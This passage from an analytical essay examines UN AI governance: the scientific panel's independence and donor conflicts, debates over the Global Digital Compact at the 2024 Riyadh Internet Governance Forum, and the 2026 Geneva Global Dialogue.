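In Kyoto Gill had promised a credible and independent assessment of AI. The panel is freer from governments than its climate counterpart. As Tucker and colleagues point out, governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The resolution gives governments no such right over the AI panel's text, and the panel's members say they had full discretion over the content. They describe their report as a broad consensus in which no member need endorse every point, which is almost the same wording as in the advisory body's report. They do not explain how they settled disagreements, although the United Kingdom had asked them in February to agree on procedures for doing so and publish them.

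Oweke argues that policymakers may ignore the findings of scientists who work in complete isolation from them. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The panel's independence from companies is more doubtful. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Candidates must declare their interests to the UN, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the preliminary report. The report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or conditions of their donations.

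In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose work the panel assesses. These ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but readers cannot judge how much they matter without the details that Tucker and colleagues had requested in July. Tucker and colleagues had also asked for a standing committee on conflicts and rules for when members must step aside.

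The role of Gill's own office is another difficulty. According to Oweke, governments did not want it to support the panel and preferred to draw on staff from across the UN. Yet the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists Gill as coordinator of its secretariat. It also lists his colleague Quintin Chou-Lambert, almost certainly the "Quinten" who answered questions for him in Kyoto. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the UN University on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation from Gill's office because it has its own policies to promote.

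When the preliminary report came out, Gill said that its findings on AI and inequality were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to UN News. "Verified" is too strong for a panel that reviews other people's research. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, although the panel itself warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel can judge that evidence independently, but the resolution gives it no right to inspect the systems or make companies provide more evidence.

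## Riyadh, December 2024: the Global Digital Compact and who takes part in AI talks

The United Nations' media advisory for the Riyadh forum, *6,000 participants from over 170 countries expected to join 19th Internet Governance* (2024), lists Gill among its 13 featured speakers. There are no known remarks by him from the meeting, on AI or on the compact. He was not on either panel of the high-level session about the compact and WSIS+20, and members of his staff spoke for the envoy's office at several smaller sessions. He may still have spoken, since the meeting had hundreds of sessions and the published captions of one of the office's events begin partway through.

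The staff members' answers are the closest the office came to replying to the compact's critics. Filippo Pierozzi, who said he had followed the consultations and negotiations from the start, moderated a town hall on the compact and joined a panel of diplomats, campaigners and company representatives. Isabel de Sola briefed members of parliament. Pierozzi called one of his answers "just my personal take", so the staff members' answers cannot be taken as Gill's views. Gill's own remarks about the negotiations date from Kyoto, before governments had a draft.

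### What governments agreed

Guterres proposed the compact in 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the UN's future. In *First IGF 2024 Open Consultations*, a February statement for the envoy's office, Dwan (2024) wanted to explore how the forum's work could contribute to the text and how the December meeting might reflect the result. The forum had little chance to contribute because there was no draft to discuss in Kyoto, and governments had already adopted the final version at the Summit of the Future in New York by the time people met in Riyadh.

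The compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, spreading the benefits of the digital economy, making online spaces safe and respectful of human rights, governing data, and governing AI. Under the AI objective, governments committed to setting up the scientific panel and starting the Global Dialogue. They left the details of both for later talks, which were still under way during the Riyadh meeting. They also asked a working group in Geneva to develop principles for governing data. A member of the envoy's staff expected the group to have its members by February 2025 and to have about a year and a half to do the work.

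In a video message published by the United Nations, Guterres called the compact "the blueprint for humanity's digital future". He told the Riyadh audience that it recognised the forum as the "primary multistakeholder platform for discussing Internet governance issues". People who feared that governments would let the forum lapse welcomed this recognition, but it covers only internet governance, and governments had chosen to create something new for AI.

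Companies, campaign groups and universities could endorse the compact on an online form. They could also leave the endorsement box blank and just describe their work towards its objectives, an option Pierozzi said was included because endorsing was difficult for some civil society organisations. Guterres was to use the answers to map who was carrying out which part of the compact. The organisers considered both the compact and its implementation "multistakeholder in nature", according to eTrade for all's copy of the town hall's listing, *IGF 2024 Open Forum #78 Global Digital Compact Townhall Meeting* (2024). That description fits the implementation, since most of the work would fall to people outside the UN, but it is much less accurate about the text, which only governments had adopted.

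### The complaint about New York

In July 2024, while the compact was still being negotiated, a group of internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, warned the UN in an open letter that the talks were mostly between states, with little access for anyone else. They worried that the compact could lead to more centralised control of the internet.

In Riyadh the United States accepted part of the complaint. Jennifer Bachus of the State Department said on the high-level panel that her government had listened to concerns that the consultation "did not meet the expectations of the stakeholders" and wanted stakeholders involved in the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (captions in Internet Governance Forum, *Looking back, moving forward*, 2024). But she also called the process inclusive and transparent, and said the United States had been constructive throughout. Fourteen months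 later, under a different president, the United States voted against the scientific panel's members.

Pierozzi answered three days after Bachus spoke, in a session organised by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Open Forum #12 Ensuring an Inclusive and Rights-Respecting Digital Future* (2024), he said that people often asked him how an intergovernmental process could be multistakeholder. He called this a tricky question and conceded that the compact was an intergovernmental process. He wanted the UN and its member states to make a concerted effort to be "as inclusive as possible" from then on.

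Gill had conceded the same thing in Kyoto when he spoke of the process's "intergovernmental bias", so the office was consistent. But a promise of inclusion is worth less once the text is final. Groups could now choose whether to help carry out the commitments, but they could no longer change them.

Pierozzi had better evidence at the town hall, the end of which is recorded in the captions for the next session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Digital cooperation* (2024). He recalled that the negotiations on the compact began with a single reference to children's rights and that the final text had, he thought, 12 or 13. He credited a big push by groups outside government. If he is right, people without a seat in the negotiations could still get words into the compact. But few diplomats want to be seen opposing children's rights, so we can't tell from this example whether campaigners could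 have won a contested point, such as who would sit in the Global Dialogue.

Fiona Alexander of American University doubted that better consultation would fix the problem. She told the Freedom Online Coalition's session that New York processes are "limited in their way to involve stakeholders" by design, and she saw no meaningful way to change that. She advised putting more effort into national and local processes. Her assessment is realistic for the General Assembly, where only states vote. Her advice helps less where a national government also excludes its critics, who are often the people who most need an international forum.

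Government-only talks can also leave out parliaments. At de Sola's briefing, one participant complained that parliamentarians "are not included in such things" and so could not have the effect expected of them, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Parliamentary Track* (2024). The moderator, Sorina Teleanu, urged them to question their foreign ministries about the coming negotiations. This matters for AI because parliaments pass the laws and approve the budgets that make a UN commitment binding on companies.

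### The case for keeping everyone at the table

Sally Wentworth, who runs the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, made the fullest defence of the multistakeholder model in Riyadh. She credited collaboration between governments, companies, engineers and civil society with raising the number of people online to 5.4 billion, and wanted governments to carry out the compact and conduct WSIS+20 in the same way. (The captions give the starting figure as "11 billion", which exceeds the world's population. A speaker on the next panel, in the Internet Governance Forum's *From Summit of the Future to WSIS+ 20* (2024), put it at one billion in 2005.)

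The growth is impressive, but cheaper phones and private investment would have produced some of it under almost any governance model. Most of the parties also gain from connecting people, so their record of building networks together is weak evidence that companies would agree to AI governance measures that hurt some of them, such as delaying a profitable product.

Others had more faith in agreements among all states. Mohammed Al Tamimi, the Saudi communications regulator, argued that a global problem needs a global effort that includes developing countries. Gill had made the same argument for the UN in Kyoto, and the advisory body's count of countries outside the smaller AI initiatives had since strengthened it.

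The speakers in Riyadh were somewhat more varied than those in Kyoto, where the high-level AI panel had nobody from an African government. Riyadh's main AI session included a senior official from Rwanda's technology ministry, a member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the EU's AI Act, and Jimena Viveros of the advisory body, according to Digital Watch's *Main Session*. Teleanu moderated this session too. In the Internet Governance Forum's *AI governance we want* (2024), she guesses that "AI" had been the main word of the meeting's first two days.

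The choice of host also affects who speaks freely. Digital Watch's *Digital futures at a crossroads* reports that Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which works with companies and campaigners on human rights online, warned that the forum faces co-optation in settings hostile to open dialogue. A host can also use the event to promote its own message. At the opening, Saudi Arabia announced a Riyadh Declaration calling for inclusive and innovative AI. Its foreword to the Internet Governance Forum summary presents the declaration as a roadmap, but the declaration was Saudi Arabia's own, and the forum has no procedure for participants to approve or reject it.

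### Too many meetings

Several speakers were more concerned about the number of new meetings the compact would create than about who had written it. Takuo Imagawa, Japan's vice-minister for communications, told the high-level panel that a top-down approach by the UN or its members could not achieve the compact's aims. He asked that outsiders have ample opportunities to help design the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. He also warned against duplicating existing forums and said that holding the Dialogue together with the Internet Governance Forum "could be a promising option".

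Torgeir Micaelsen, a Norwegian state secretary, spoke of a "paradox of inclusion". Each new forum gives a small country another place to speak, but its few officials then have more meetings to cover, and the country can end up with less influence than before. Norway can afford to send people to most of these meetings, but many poorer countries cannot.

In Kyoto, Gill had given this burden on small delegations as his reason for bringing digital discussions together at the UN. Micaelsen thought the same burden was a reason for governments to build on existing forums instead. The compact added two bodies on AI and did not remove any.

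Stefan Schnorr of Germany went further than either, calling the forum "the only instrument" for carrying out the compact successfully. That overstates what the forum can do. It has no binding powers or large budget, so it can help people find partners and compare methods, but it cannot pay for a data centre or enforce a safety rule.

Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for communications, had more basic worries. She said infrastructure reached about 95 per cent of the country, but many people had no electricity to charge a phone, and the government had connected only 2 per cent of schools. She wanted the forum to become more practical, for example by bringing governments and companies together to find cheaper devices. She saw little advantage in having one efficient forum instead of five if it produced nothing.

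The envoy's office had a reply on duplication. Pierozzi said the compact and the older WSIS commitments were a "stack", in which each adds to the other, rather than diverging. De Sola told parliamentarians that the compact was "the icing on a big cake". Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO gave a reason for adding it, pointing out that the governments at the original summit had not foreseen AI or digital platforms. On the same panel, however, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme thought the summit's basic framework was still valid and had adapted.

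At the session after the town hall, a Dutch official asked why the compact had no links to the WSIS action lines, the list of tasks that UN agencies had been working through for 20 years. The speaker from the envoy's office did not know, but said UN agencies had since drawn up a table matching the two. The table was useful, but negotiators could have spared the agencies this work by including the links in the text.

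The session also included an example of help that did not depend on any new forum. A Finnish ambassador said her country had sent an expert to Zambia for six months to work on a national AI strategy. A government that has worked out what it wants from AI is better placed to use a seat at the UN. The ambassador said the main obstacle was money, as did several people in the audience, one of whom complained that rich countries were not keeping their aid promises.

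### The forum survives

There was little disagreement in Riyadh about the forum's future. The United States wanted the General Assembly to extend its mandate beyond 2025, while Japan and the United Kingdom raised the possibility of making it permanent. The forum's Leadership Panel, which Cerf chaired, made renewal its main aim for WSIS+20. Maria Fernanda Garza, a business representative on the panel, admitted that it would have to answer criticism of the forum's results, visibility and accessibility, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet We Want* (2024). Her colleague Lise Fuhr wanted the UN budget to pay for the secretariat so that private donations could support other work.

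The General Assembly concluded WSIS+20 in December 2025 and made the forum permanent. Its supporters no longer have to campaign for its survival every ten years, and the fear that the compact would push it aside has so far proved wrong. But the forum still has no power to make decisions. Governments did not take up Japan's idea of combining it with the Global Dialogue, and the most important UN discussion of AI would take place elsewhere.

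### Who spoke in Geneva

According to a United Nations notice about the Global Dialogue's launch event in 2025, non-governmental speakers would make statements at regular intervals among those of member states. At many UN meetings, by contrast, non-governmental groups speak last, when ministers have left and time is short.

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups were due to take part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). On the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) gave a keynote address at what APC (2026) describes as a multistakeholder plenary within the high-level governmental segment. The plenary's subject was how the various dialogues on AI could complement one another,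 the question Japan and Norway had raised in Riyadh.

Less than three years after the same network complained to Gill in Kyoto about the consultations on the compact, it had a keynote in the part of the programme meant for governments. Its access had clearly improved, but it is harder to say whether the network gained any influence, because the meeting produced little that anyone could have influenced.

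Guterres opened the Dialogue with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that he hoped such broad participation would lead to concrete action. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of global AI governance. Governments with strict AI laws and governments with none could both support that. On AI, the first Dialogue suggests a risk that everyone will attend without committing to anything, whereas the critics of New York had feared that states would use the UN to take control of digital policy.

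The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. By November 2026, its new co-chairs were planning the months of consultation beforehand. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that they use the scientific panel's work to guide those consultations and the meeting's structure. This would give governments and people outside government the same evidence to debate, and make it harder for general statements to take up the two days.

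### A framework within a year

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

The compact shows how difficult that timetable would be to meet. De Sola told parliamentarians that negotiating it had taken two years, and governments then needed another 11 months to agree on how the scientific panel and the Dialogue would work. Independent oversight would be far more contentious than either body, and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had already objected to a panel that only writes reports. Guterres will also no longer be in office to lead the effort.

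A one-year deadline also makes it harder to include people, because proper consultation takes time. The process behind the compact drew complaints even though it lasted twice as long. If governments try to meet the deadline, non-governmental groups will need to know early whether they can see drafts and propose wording, which is what Wolfgang Kleinwächter asked Gill in Kyoto.
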